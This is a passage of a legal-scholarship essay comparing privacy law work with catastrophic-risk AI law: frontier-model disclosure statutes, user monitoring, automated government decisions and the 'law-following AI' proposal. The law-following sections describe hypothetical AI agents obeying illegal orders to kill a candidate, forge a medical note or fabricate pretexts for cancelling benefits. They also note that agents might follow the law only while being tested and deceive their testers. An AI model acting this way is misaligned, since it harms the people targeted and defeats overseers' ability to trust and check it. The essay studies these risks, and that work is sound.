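The list let scholars study new problems without first arguing about whether those problems involved privacy. In their 2024 essay *Distinguishing Privacy Law*, Angel and Calo accept that this was productive but think it has gone too far. In their view, a harm now counts as a privacy problem if courts, officials and established scholars talk about it as one. They say nobody can explain why a police drone at an apartment window and Facebook hiding financial advertisements from women would both fit in at a privacy conference, while a fake news headline on TikTok would not.

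They also argue that a very broad idea of privacy hides conflicts. An auditor needs to know applicants' race to find out whether hiring software rejects Black applicants more often, but a strict privacy rule might stop the employer from collecting that information. If fairness is itself part of privacy, both sides of the dispute can claim to protect privacy, and the concept doesn't help to choose between them. The broad idea also makes it harder to choose the right regulator, since the FTC knows more about data practices and the Justice Department's civil rights lawyers know more about discrimination.

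This criticism weakens privacy theory more than privacy law, because a legislature can forbid a list of practices without explaining what they have in common. Newer laws often do this.

### Bans and deleted models

Maryland's privacy law, in effect since October 2025, forbids companies from selling sensitive data such as health records, even if the customer consents. Companies may collect such data only when it is strictly necessary for a product or service the customer asked for. The EU AI Act has banned some uses of AI since February 2025, including, in most cases, inferring employees' emotions at work.

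American regulators have also ordered companies to delete models built on unlawfully obtained data. This remedy is called algorithmic disgorgement, after ordinary disgorgement, which takes away a wrongdoer's profits. If a company had to delete only the data, it could keep the model, the most valuable thing it had made from the data.

The FTC obtained this remedy in its case against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company misled people about when it would apply face recognition to their pictures, and that it kept photos it had promised to delete when users closed their accounts. Everalbum had also extracted millions of faces from users' photos and combined them with public datasets to develop face recognition technology, which it sold to businesses. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum paid no fine but had to delete the photos from closed accounts,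 the facial data it had taken without express consent, and any face recognition models it had developed with users' photos.

Deletion would be harder to apply to a frontier model. Training one can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the unlawful data might be a tiny part of the training data, so a court could find deletion disproportionate. Engineers have no reliable way to remove only the influence of that data. If the developer has published the model, other people will also have copies. Catastrophic-risk researchers could still learn from the remedy, because the frontier laws described below rely mainly on fines and contain little about making a company destroy a dangerous model.

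### What frontier developers must disclose

Researchers who study catastrophic risk want developers to publish safety frameworks, which explain how a company will test its models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. They also want incident reports to the government, outside audits, and safe ways for employees to raise concerns.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) contains most of this. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or escapes its developer's or user's control. The chatbot suicides would not qualify, however many there were, because each is a separate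 incident.

A large developer (one with revenue above the act's $500 million threshold) must publish its framework, follow it and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. When it releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months.

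Every frontier developer, large or small, has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) counts as an incident only once somebody has died or been injured, so the report loses much of its value as an early warning.

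SB 53 also forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a serious danger or a violation of the act to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell anyone who uses it each month what the investigation has found. These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who finds a problem must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

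Other governments have adopted similar duties:

| Law or code | Dates | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Published framework, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 1, 2027 | Published framework, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | In force from the start of 2027 | Duties similar to California's, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |
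| EU code of practice | Published July 2025; EU enforcement powers began in August 2026 | Framework and model reports for the EU's AI Office, incident reports within 2 to 15 days, outside evaluation in most cases |

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity." She signed amendments on March 27, 2026 that brought the act closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, lists the 72-hour deadline as a remaining difference. New York also gave its Department of Financial Services broad power to write and enforce rules, while California's statute gives no agency general rulemaking power. Morrison Foerster's *New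 York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts New York's maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, the same as California's.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the EU's voluntary code, according to LawAI. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, and ten for a death. They have fifteen days for other serious harm, including violations of fundamental rights, so a European incident report could in principle cover discrimination. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* cautions that neither the code nor the European Commission's guidelines bind companies or courts. However, the Commission has said it will focus enforcement on whether signatories follow the code.

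### Who checks the frameworks?

*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that SB 53 sets no minimum standard. A company could publish a framework admitting that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks and still comply. The paper also objects that nobody outside a company has to verify the company's claims, so the state will probably catch only egregious violations.

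A July 2025 version of California's SB 53, which the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analyzed, would have required annual outside audits from 2030. The final act requires large developers only to describe how they use third parties to assess risk. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, identifies Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

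Audits won't make up for a missing standard, because an auditor who checks whether a company follows its own framework will give a good report even if the framework requires very little. Americans for Responsible Innovation preferred the RAISE Act because the version New York's legislature passed required reasonable safety protocols. Later amendments removed much of that advantage by bringing the act into line with California's.

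### Trade secrets

Even a demanding framework is of little use to the public if the company can redact the important parts. In *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, Hattingh (2025) found that bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan all let developers redact whatever they considered necessary to protect trade secrets. Hattingh is a doctoral candidate at Yale Law School and a former LawAI fellow.

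Almost any information can be a trade secret if a company keeps it confidential and gains a commercial advantage from the secrecy. Suppose a developer invents a cheap new safety test that competitors could copy once they knew the basic idea. The developer could lawfully redact the whole test, and readers could not judge whether it was any good.

Hattingh proposes that companies should not be able to withhold a trade secret if the public needs it to understand a catastrophic risk or how the company is managing that risk. Hattingh also proposes letting the attorney general review and challenge redactions, with the company getting a chance to respond. SB 53 as passed contains neither change, but it requires a developer to describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, and to keep the unredacted document for five years.

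Hattingh fears that an unlimited exemption today would let AI developers argue later that they had reasonably expected secrecy, and that a stricter law therefore takes their property. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property without compensation, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property. A company's claim depends heavily on its reasonable expectations. Monsanto had a claim over pesticide data that it submitted while the government was promising secrecy, but not over data it submitted without such a promise. In 2002, an appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law on disclosing tobacco ingredients even though nobody had promised the companies secrecy, because such recipes had traditionally had legal protection.

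Some lawyers have the opposite concern. Andrea Martinez, in the *American University Business Law Review*, points out that SB 53 allows redactions only in published documents, although developers often hold other companies' secrets under confidentiality agreements. The act partly addresses this by exempting incident reports from public records requests. Officials must also strongly consider trade secrets before sharing a report with another agency.

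### xAI's challenge to California

A current lawsuit over AB 2013, a different California law, will test some of these arguments. AB 2013 requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data that covers 12 topics, including where the data came from and whether they contain personal information. xAI sued in December 2025, claiming that the law took its trade secrets and forced it to speak.

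Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, doubts xAI's property claim. A company can disclose that it filters its data without revealing how, and OpenAI and Anthropic have already posted summaries. California's position is weakest on older models because the law reaches back to systems released since January 2022, and companies can't undo past decisions to offer those systems in the state.

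The Supreme Court generally lets governments require businesses to disclose "purely factual" and uncontroversial information about what they sell. Sokhansanj (2026) explains in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that xAI wants to use its free speech claim to confine that rule to preventing deceptive advertising or to speech that proposes a sale. If courts agreed, many financial, environmental and health disclosures would be open to challenge as well. xAI also wants strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a law to pass.

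In March 2026, a federal judge applied a middle level of scrutiny and refused to block AB 2013 while the case continued. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's complaint that xAI had resorted to "generalizations and hypotheticals." The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard xAI's appeal on November 18 and had not ruled ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

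Hattingh expects SB 53 and the RAISE Act to survive a property claim more easily, because they exempt trade secrets and address the risk of mass death. They may be more vulnerable to a free speech claim, because a safety framework contains the company's opinion about which dangers are serious, while a training data summary is mostly factual. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California rule that made online businesses assess how their services might expose children to harmful material. A court could distinguish SB 53 from that rule because SB 53 is about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, not lawful speech.

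The case has also brought the two legal communities together. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, one of the groups Jaan Tallinn's advisers recommended for funding, filed a brief supporting California. The Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project signed it. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a separate brief in which the institute, a free speech center at Columbia University, also defends transparency laws.

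### Watching users for dangerous misuse

This alliance would be harder to maintain if the information came from users. A developer can't stop someone from using its chatbot to design a virus unless it notices the attempt, which usually means scanning conversations. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025), a LawAI commentary, considers how the law might require some of this scanning without creating general surveillance.

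At present, monitoring is largely up to the companies. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act restricts access to users' messages but makes exceptions for consent, the ordinary running of a service, and emergencies. A developer may therefore ban a suspicious user and, if it believes someone is in immediate danger, tell the police. It has no clear duty to do either, and the user can move to another company's model.

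One alternative is a duty to report. Federal law already requires online services to report child sexual abuse material when they find it, but doesn't require them to look for it. This distinction has kept the law constitutional, because the Fourth Amendment doesn't apply to a private company that chooses to scan its own service. But a company can avoid the duty by not looking, or by encrypting conversations so that it can't.

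De Mello Barreto's other model is recordkeeping. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires banks to keep records of customers and transactions and to report some transactions. The Supreme Court upheld the Act in 1974, partly because the government needed legal process to get the records and because the rules covered particular kinds of transactions. An AI law could likewise cover only conversations that suggest an attempt to build a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure.

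De Mello Barreto concedes that conversations with a chatbot are more revealing than bank records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant for a phone's location history even though the phone company holds it. The Court considered how revealing the data were, how much they covered and whether people could avoid producing them. Chatbot conversations are also revealing and cover a lot, and people may find them hard to avoid as they come to need AI for their work.

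The commentary therefore suggests safeguards. Automated systems would scan only for a fixed list of dangers, and companies could not send unflagged conversations to the government in bulk. Companies would delete records after a set time, and police could not use the records to investigate other crimes. Independent boards would watch for expansion of the monitoring, and users could sue over improper access.

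The commentary doesn't resolve a legal problem with the scanning. The reporting law survived because companies were free not to search. If a statute ordered them to scan every conversation, they would lose that defense and might be carrying out a government search. The 1974 banking case is a weaker precedent than it seems, because it was about keeping and reporting records of transactions, not about reading what customers wrote.

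Scanning for something rare also produces many false alarms. Suppose people hold a billion chatbot conversations a day, and 100 of them are real attempts to build a weapon. A scanner catches 90% of those and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the rest:

- Real attempts flagged: 90% × 100 = 90
- Innocent conversations flagged: 1,000,000,000 / 10,000 = about 100,000

Fewer than one flag in a thousand would be correct. The others would come from people such as biology students, novelists and security researchers, and reviewers would have to read many of their conversations to learn that the flags were wrong. A second automated check could reduce how many they read but would probably miss some real attempts.

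### Who has answered LawAI?

No privacy scholar appears to have published a direct reply to de Mello Barreto, but the field's older work suggests how one would respond. Neil Richards argued in *Intellectual Privacy* (2008) that people need to read and think unobserved to develop their own ideas, and that surveillance discourages them from exploring unpopular ones. Many people now use chatbots for that kind of thinking.

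In Solove's terms, the LawAI safeguards deal mainly with processing and dissemination. Deletion reduces the risk from insecure storage, and the limit on police use keeps the data from being used for a new purpose. The safeguards do much less about surveillance, because a user who knows that software reads every message may stay silent even if no human sees the conversation. Angel and Calo's complaint applies here too, since the taxonomy helps identify the harm but can't determine how much of it is worth accepting to prevent an epidemic.

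A privacy scholar could also question whether the Bank Secrecy Act is a model of restraint. Congress added a general requirement to report suspicious activity in the 1990s, and financial institutions filed about 4.6 million of these reports in the 2023 fiscal year. An AI law that began with biological weapons could expand in the same way. De Mello Barreto's best answer is that companies already monitor users under vague policies, so a statute with firm limits might give people more privacy than they have now.

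Company lawyers have discussed the conflict between privacy and safety more openly. Whitford (2026), in *Counsel for Anthropic, OpenAI flag privacy tradeoffs in AI safety*, quotes Anthropic's Mengyi Xu calling it one of the "hardest questions" the company deals with daily. OpenAI's Daniel Kehl said that safety and privacy were converging in debates about young users. Lawsuits like the one over the Florida State shooting push companies toward more monitoring, since a company with a duty to warn would need to know whom to warn about.

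Some engineering, by contrast, limits what companies can see. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* describes stored conversations as a valuable target for hackers, and reports that in May 2026 Meta launched a WhatsApp mode in which it can't read users' conversations with its AI. Hardware designed to keep the provider out processes those conversations. A reporting law would have little effect on that mode because Meta would have nothing to report, but a recordkeeping law might force Meta to redesign or withdraw it.

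## What limits a government that acts through AI?

A government agency that uses AI can do things no company can, such as sending people to prison, and it is often harder to sue. Mainstream scholars have mostly asked what the agency owes a person when its software makes a decision about them, and their answer starts from due process. Catastrophic-risk researchers ask what would stop a president from breaking the law if AI agents replaced the soldiers and civil servants who now carry out orders.

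### Colorado's 900 wrong rules

American administrative law traditionally separates general rules from individual decisions. An agency usually has to publish a proposed rule and let the public comment before adopting it, and it has to give a person notice and a chance to be heard before cutting off their benefits. Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) argues that software makes rules and decides individual cases at once, usually without the safeguards for either.

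Much of the evidence came from Colorado. Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system. One rule denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer by applying income and asset limits that no law authorized. The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions, and caseworkers entered fictitious data to get around the errors.

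If Colorado had proposed the cancer rule openly, patients' groups could have objected before it took effect. Because the rule existed only in code, people discovered it when they lost their insurance. A Denver newspaper reported the problem in May 2005, but the state didn't correct the rule until March 2007.

The design of a government website can change policy. In 2005, a drop-down menu in Florida's online application for public assistance had no option for a relative applying on a child's behalf. State law allowed such applications, but the website was the only way to apply and staff couldn't override it.

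Software also weakens the protections for individuals. The systems in Colorado and Texas kept no record of the facts and rules behind each step of a decision, so nobody could properly explain a refusal. Citron also warned that hearing officers tend to presume the computer is right. An expert witness could show them otherwise, but hiring one costs money.

### Who pays for the expert?

The Supreme Court set out its test for how much procedure the government owes in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about a man whose disability benefits had stopped before he got a hearing. Courts weigh three factors:

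- how much the person stands to lose
- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how far an extra safeguard would reduce it
- the government's interest, including what the safeguard would cost

Eldridge lost, largely because he could answer in writing beforehand and get a full hearing and back pay later.

Suppose a cancer patient gets a letter saying that her Medicaid has ended because her income is too high. The real cause is a limit in the software that isn't in any statute. She asks the state to keep paying until she has a hearing, and to hire an expert to examine the software.

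The first factor strongly favors her, because later repayment can't make up for missed treatment. The second does too, because the letter gives her no way to find the mistake, and her payslips won't help when the state already has her income right. On the third factor, a few more weeks of coverage would cost the state fairly little. She therefore has a good case for keeping her insurance until the hearing.

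The expert is a harder request. Say the examination costs $50,000 and has a 20% chance of finding an error, and that the patient would otherwise lose $10,000 worth of coverage:

- Expected benefit to one patient: 20% × $10,000 = $2,000
- Expected benefit if the same rule affects 2,000 patients: 2,000 × $2,000 = $4 million

Citron expected courts to refuse the expert because of the cost, since the *Mathews* test is bad at comparing one large expense with benefits that build up over many cases. But a judge could count all 2,000 patients, because the Court in *Mathews* called for procedures that suit "the generality of cases." In practice, though, one patient usually doesn't know the other 1,999 exist. A class action can help with that, and lawyers in Colorado brought one.

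Citron proposed moving much of the burden to the agency, which would test its software, keep an audit trail of each decision, and let outsiders examine the code. At her hearing, a patient would then have a record of the rule the computer had applied.

### Loomis, Houston and Michigan

Courts have since decided several cases about government software, with mixed results. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged a six-year prison sentence because the judge had seen a score predicting that he was likely to commit more crimes. The score came from COMPAS, a program whose maker kept its method secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, reasoning that Loomis could check the information about himself and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. It told judges not to treat such a score as decisive and required a written warning about the program's limits, though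 the warning is of little use to a defendant who suspects a mistake in the formula.

Teachers in Houston did better a year later. Their school district used secret software from the company SAS to estimate how much each teacher had raised students' test scores, and it could dismiss teachers whose results were low. A federal judge let their due process claim go to trial because they had no way to check the calculations. The judge also noted that correcting one teacher's score could change other teachers' scores. SAS didn't have to reveal its code, since the district could instead stop firing people based on scores they couldn't verify, which it agreed to do in a settlement.

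Michigan's system for detecting unemployment fraud did far more damage. One of its methods was to spread a worker's earnings evenly over a three-month quarter. If someone earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter and was then laid off, the computer assigned $500 to every week, including the seven without pay. A truthful claim for those seven weeks looked like fraud. The state sent questionnaires to online accounts that many people no longer checked, and the system could treat a failure to answer as grounds for finding fraud. Penalties reached four times the disputed amount.

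The state later reviewed fraud findings from 2013 to 2015:

| Findings reviewed | Number | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First review, computer alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| Full review, computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Full review, some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

In 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court allowed people falsely accused of fraud to seek damages from the state for violating their due process rights, and the state agreed to pay $20 million. By then, some had waited at least eight years.

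A similar episode in 2025 involved no advanced AI. Immigration officials ran the names of about 1.3 million foreign students through a federal crime database and got roughly 6,400 matches. They then ended thousands of students' records in the system that tracks their legal status, mostly without warning the students or letting them respond. One student, Akshar Patel, had matched because of a reckless driving charge that a court had already dismissed. Judges around the country issued dozens of temporary orders, many of them based on administrative law, either alongside due process or instead of it. The government began restoring the records within weeks. Citron had described the same kind of name matching in 2008, in programs that identified parents who owed child support and passengers who couldn't fly.

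### Should people have a right to a human decision?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to avoid fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. It has exceptions, for example when a national law authorizes the automation and provides safeguards. In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily, so a bank can't avoid the rule just by having an employee sign the refusal.

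Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, reads *Loomis* as an American step in the same direction but doubts that a general right makes sense. Huq considers whether human decisions are more accurate, whether people need to take part and hear reasons, whether machines fail to treat people as individuals, and whether automation harms society, and concludes that none of these justifies a general right. Because people also design and train the software, the dispute is about when humans should be involved.

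Huq would instead give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision," one that meets standards of due process, privacy and equality. A preference for human judgment can lead to worse results, as it did in Flint, Michigan. Under pressure from residents, the city stopped using software that was good at finding dangerous water pipes, and its crews then found them at a much lower rate. Huq would still keep machines away from moral judgments, and from tasks where no measurable quantity tracks what the government cares about. The Houston scores might fall under that second exception.

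In 2019, Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argued for human judges on grounds other than accuracy. In a democracy, they said, people who judge others should be liable to face judgment themselves, and no machine will ever stand trial. This is a good argument about prison sentences, but it seems much weaker for deciding whether a family's income is below a fixed limit.

The Michigan figures give some support to both sides. Findings with human involvement were wrong about half as often as fully automated ones, although those cases may have differed in other ways, and 44% is still a very high error rate. Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in 2022 and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the supervision these policies expect. Human review probably helps when the reviewer has time, fresh evidence and the power to reverse the result.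 Huq retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost housing assistance because of an automated background check, until an official investigated and found the error.

### An agent that obeys any order

Due process cases usually assume that the government will obey a court once it loses. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) consider a government that is trying to get away with breaking the law. They worry about the "AI henchman," an agent that serves whoever gives it orders and complies with the law only when breaking it would hurt that person.

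In one hypothetical, a president who is losing an election in 2032 secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill the opposing candidate. The agents learn that the candidate will cross a bridge in a self-driving bus, take control of the bus and steer it over the side. A human soldier would have had a legal duty to refuse the order, and might have reported it.

Officials who refuse illegal orders do so mainly because they could be imprisoned or sued, or, in some cases, because they believe they ought to obey the law. Neither reason applies to an AI that follows its boss's orders even when they are illegal, and the offer of a lighter sentence wouldn't get it to testify against its boss. An aspiring dictator today needs the cooperation of thousands of soldiers, police officers and civil servants, but would need far fewer people if software could do enough of their work.

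In another of O'Keefe and colleagues' examples, a prison warden punishes a prisoner by forging a doctor's note that stops his medication, and the prisoner permanently loses some of his sight. He can sue the warden under a federal civil rights statute, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI agent runs the prison and forges the note, the prisoner can't sue it, because the statute allows suits only against a "person." The medical staff aren't liable because they believed the note, and the state is immune.

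This example may understate the prisoner's options. He could sue the officials who put the agent in charge, but he would probably have to prove that they knew of a serious risk and ignored it. That is much harder than proving that a warden forged a note.

### Which laws, and who would enforce them?

O'Keefe had proposed the idea in a 2022 series of posts, also called *Law-Following AI*, as a way to improve AI's long-term future. The 2025 article says the case for it doesn't depend on whether AI could cause human extinction.

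The proposal treats an AI agent as a "legal actor," which has duties but need not have any rights. O'Keefe and colleagues offer the analogy that if a knife could detect when someone was about to commit murder with it and retract its blade, it could reasonably have a duty to do so. The agent would have to follow the central parts of constitutional and criminal law and basic tort law, but not every minor rule. When the law is uncertain, it might sometimes take an action that could turn out to be illegal, as careful people do.

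Earlier scholars who discussed machines that obey the law mostly imagined programmers translating statutes into code, the process that produced Colorado's 900 wrong rules. Current AI models can read the statutes themselves, which avoids the translation. But a model's misreading of a statute may not be written down anywhere, whereas Colorado's programmers could eventually list their mistakes and correct them one by one.

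O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several ways to enforce the duty. An agent would have to pass a test of whether it follows the law before an agency gave it a sensitive job. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan 2025) adds that this means checking that it obeys the law even when someone instructs it not to. Courts could cancel official orders that came from an AI henchman. Government agents could refuse to deal with agents that lacked a certificate, and chips could block them from running. LawAI has since published "Treaty-Following AI," which extends the idea to international agreements.

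They would apply the strictest rules to government and are less sure about private companies, where requiring approval in advance could slow innovation and restrict personal freedom. They also consider keeping AI agents out of government altogether, but doubt this would work, partly because officials may need trusted AI to supervise other AI, and partly because foreign governments might use AI agents anyway.

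### Objections to law-following AI

When the law is unclear, as it often is, an AI agent could rely on its own reading, but it might reach a strange conclusion and act on it thousands of times. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing to have the agent predict what a court would decide. The agent would have to leave some facts out of its prediction, such as whether the judge takes bribes. Predicting court decisions also gives little guidance on the many limits on presidential power that never come before a court.

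The executive branch relies on its own lawyers for those questions, mainly in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. In 2002, that office advised that brutal interrogation methods were legal, and its new head, Jack Goldsmith, withdrew the main opinion two years later. An AI agent that accepted the office's opinions as law would have gone along with the interrogations until then, but if it rejected them, it would be overruling the president's lawyers. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether agents should defer to the office. They also worry that one judge could change the behavior of every government agent at once, and suggest that randomly chosen panels of judges from around the country should decide such disputes first.

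Law-following agents would presumably enforce unjust laws, such as the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, which required officials to help return people who had escaped from slavery. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that such agents would not be morally perfect, and they don't rule out letting agents reason about ethics too. The same problem limits how well the proposal protects against a dictator. A leader who controls the legislature can change the law first and then give lawful orders. Law-following agents would carry out those orders, which human officials could still resist by resigning or stalling.

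A reader of *Law-Following AI 1*, the first of the 2022 posts, asked why law is needed at all if an AI that follows human preferences will comply with obviously good laws anyway. The 2025 article answers that law is more legitimate. A few developers would have to decide whose preferences count, whereas voters choose the legislature and courts settle disputes about what its laws mean. This is the best argument for the proposal, at least in a working democracy.

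The agent also has to obey the law in practice. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that current training methods can't guarantee this, and that advanced agents may deceive the people who test them. An agent that recognized a test might follow the law only during the test. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, examines the law and the engineering separately and finds a precedent in Spanish law for the legal part. The engineering is the bigger obstacle, because legislatures can create a new kind of legal actor fairly easily but nobody can yet prove that a model will stay honest.

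### The unitary artificial executive

O'Keefe and colleagues focus on illegal orders, but AI could also strengthen a president who breaks no law. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, a lecture at the University of Toledo, placed AI in the long history of growing presidential power. According to an abstract from the Law and Technology Workshop (2025), presidents may gain broad emergency powers to handle AI crises, near-perfect automated law enforcement, and control over public information through AI propaganda. Oversight of national security may also weaken as AI speeds up decisions.

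The lecture's title refers to unitary executive theory, the theory that the president controls the whole executive branch. In practice, no president can supervise some two million civilian employees, so agencies have a good deal of independence. In a response to the lecture, DiNapoli (2026) identifies the fifth mechanism as the possibility that AI will make such control real. DiNapoli quotes Rozenshtein's central claim that the "real constraint on presidential power has always been practical, not constitutional."

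That claim may be too strong, because courts sometimes stop presidents, as they did in the students' cases in 2025. But it points to a gap in the law-following proposal. Suppose a president orders AI agents to audit every taxpayer who has made even a small mistake. Each audit could be legal, and law-following agents would do all of them. Until now, a shortage of auditors has protected most of those taxpayers.

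Executive-power specialists have taken an interest in the argument. Goldsmith, now a Harvard law professor, invited Rozenshtein to a seminar and interviewed him about it. In May 2026, *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, by O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, set out a research agenda on what happens when AI comes "for the federal workforce," under this administration or a later one. The same month, LawAI published a commentary, "Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments." Its title borrows the Constitution's phrase for the Senate's power to approve treaties and senior appointments.

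### A hearing or a refusal?

Suppose a governor orders a state's benefits system to cancel Medicaid for people who gave money to a rival. An AI henchman would do it and could invent a different believable reason for each person. Every victim could ask for a hearing, but each would be disputing a false detail in one file, and the pattern might never be discovered. A law-following agent would refuse the order, so nobody would lose coverage.

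Even if nobody gives an illegal order, a law-following agent that has passed its test and is trying to comply could misread the Medicaid statute and cut off 2,000 cancer patients. The duty to design the agent well would offer no further protection, and it gives the patients no claim of their own. They would need notice, a hearing and someone with the power to restore their insurance.

O'Keefe and colleagues partly recognize this. They suggest that Congress could let people sue the federal government for harm done by its AI henchmen, without the usual immunities. But such suits would cover only agents that weren't built to follow the law, so they would not help these patients.

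The newer work makes little use of the older work on this point. *Law-Following AI* takes its central idea of regulating through design from Lessig and cites other established scholars, including Balkin, but its discussion of abuses of government power cites neither Citron nor *Mathews v. Eldridge*. The two groups do meet, though. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-day meeting of more than forty scholars, and its co-authors include Inyoung Cheong, who also presented at the 2025 privacy conference.

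Citron's work would be useful to them, because due process is part of the constitutional law these agents are supposed to follow. An agent that cancels benefits would have to apply the *Mathews* test to its own conduct to judge whether its letter gives enough notice. It would also need to keep the audit trail that Citron wanted for claimants. An inspector could use the same record to see which orders the agent had refused and who gave them.

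## Why did the two sides choose different questions?

Nobody seems to have asked both groups of scholars why they work on what they do. The closest evidence comes from two studies, one of each group. John Bliss's *Existential Advocacy* (2024) reports on three years of research among lawyers and other advocates who work on existential risk, much of it at the Legal Priorities Project. Angel's *Understanding the Techno-Legal Imaginaries of American Privacy Law Scholars* (2023) examines what privacy scholars hope the law will achieve. Neither study has a comparison group, so explaining the difference requires comparing the two studies and checking each explanation against dates and what scholars have written about their own choices.

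### Starting from an injury or from a ranking

Much of the established field's work starts with something that has already happened. Citron began with wrong decisions in Colorado's benefits system, and the critics of Section 230 begin with a statute and the people it leaves without a remedy. Ryan Calo's 2025 book *Law and Technology: A Methodical Approach* sets out a four-step method. A scholar defines a technology and what is new about it, identifies whom it affects, compares the effects with a stated idea of how things ought to be, and recommends legal changes. Calo told Hendrix (2025), in *Ryan Calo Wants to Change the Relationship Between Law and Technology*, that most scholars in the field already do something close to this. These scholars have to defend their choice of subject, but they don't have to rank it against every other problem.

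The Legal Priorities Project worked in the opposite order, choosing a problem first and then working backward from the result it wanted to find legal questions. Bliss watched 59 of its online meetings over five months in 2021 and 2022, and interviewed 53 people there and at other organizations. The project aimed to start with no favored cause and to be willing to work on anything. To choose a problem, it applied the importance, neglectedness and tractability test, which favors problems that hurt many people badly, that few others are working on, and that could realistically be reduced.

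Bliss saw the group change its subject because of this test. At first the project concentrated on engineered pandemics, because lawsuits over unsafe laboratories looked feasible. Its members thought AI was also highly important but harder for lawyers to influence, and they moved to it when new openings for law and policy appeared. They applied the same reasoning to small decisions, and debated at length whether commenting on a UN declaration about future generations would make enough difference to justify the time.

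Bliss cites a 2008 study by Deborah Rhode in which only 14% of public interest law organizations had extensive formal processes for making decisions. Those organizations aren't law faculties, so the figure is only a rough guide to how professors choose topics.

The difference in method is well documented, but it can't by itself explain the interest in catastrophe. Effective altruists were already ranking causes in the 2000s and early 2010s, and the ranking led them to global health and poverty. Their priorities changed as they began to give more weight to future people and to forecasts about new technology.

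Some scholars have also come to study catastrophe without the ranking. Richard Posner, a federal judge and law professor, published *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* in 2004, and Cass Sunstein published *Worst-Case Scenarios* in 2007. Bliss describes them as the two most cited scholars in American legal academia, yet few others took up the subject. Posner blamed lawyers' neglect of it on their poor grasp of science and mathematics. That explanation fits the Legal Priorities Project badly, because most people in Bliss's study had no scientific training either.

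The established method also allows scholars to look ahead. Calo told Hendrix that legislators tend to regulate whichever version of a technology a company has shown them. Nevada, for instance, wrote an early law around Google's driverless car that applied whenever a computer did a driver's job. Makers of luxury cars then realized that lane correction and self-parking would require a special license plate and a $10 million bond, and the state had to start over within a year. Calo wants a return to technology assessment, the advance study of new technologies that an expert office did for Congress from the 1970s to the 1990s. A scholar who took that advice could easily end up studying frontier models.

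### What kind of future should the law protect?

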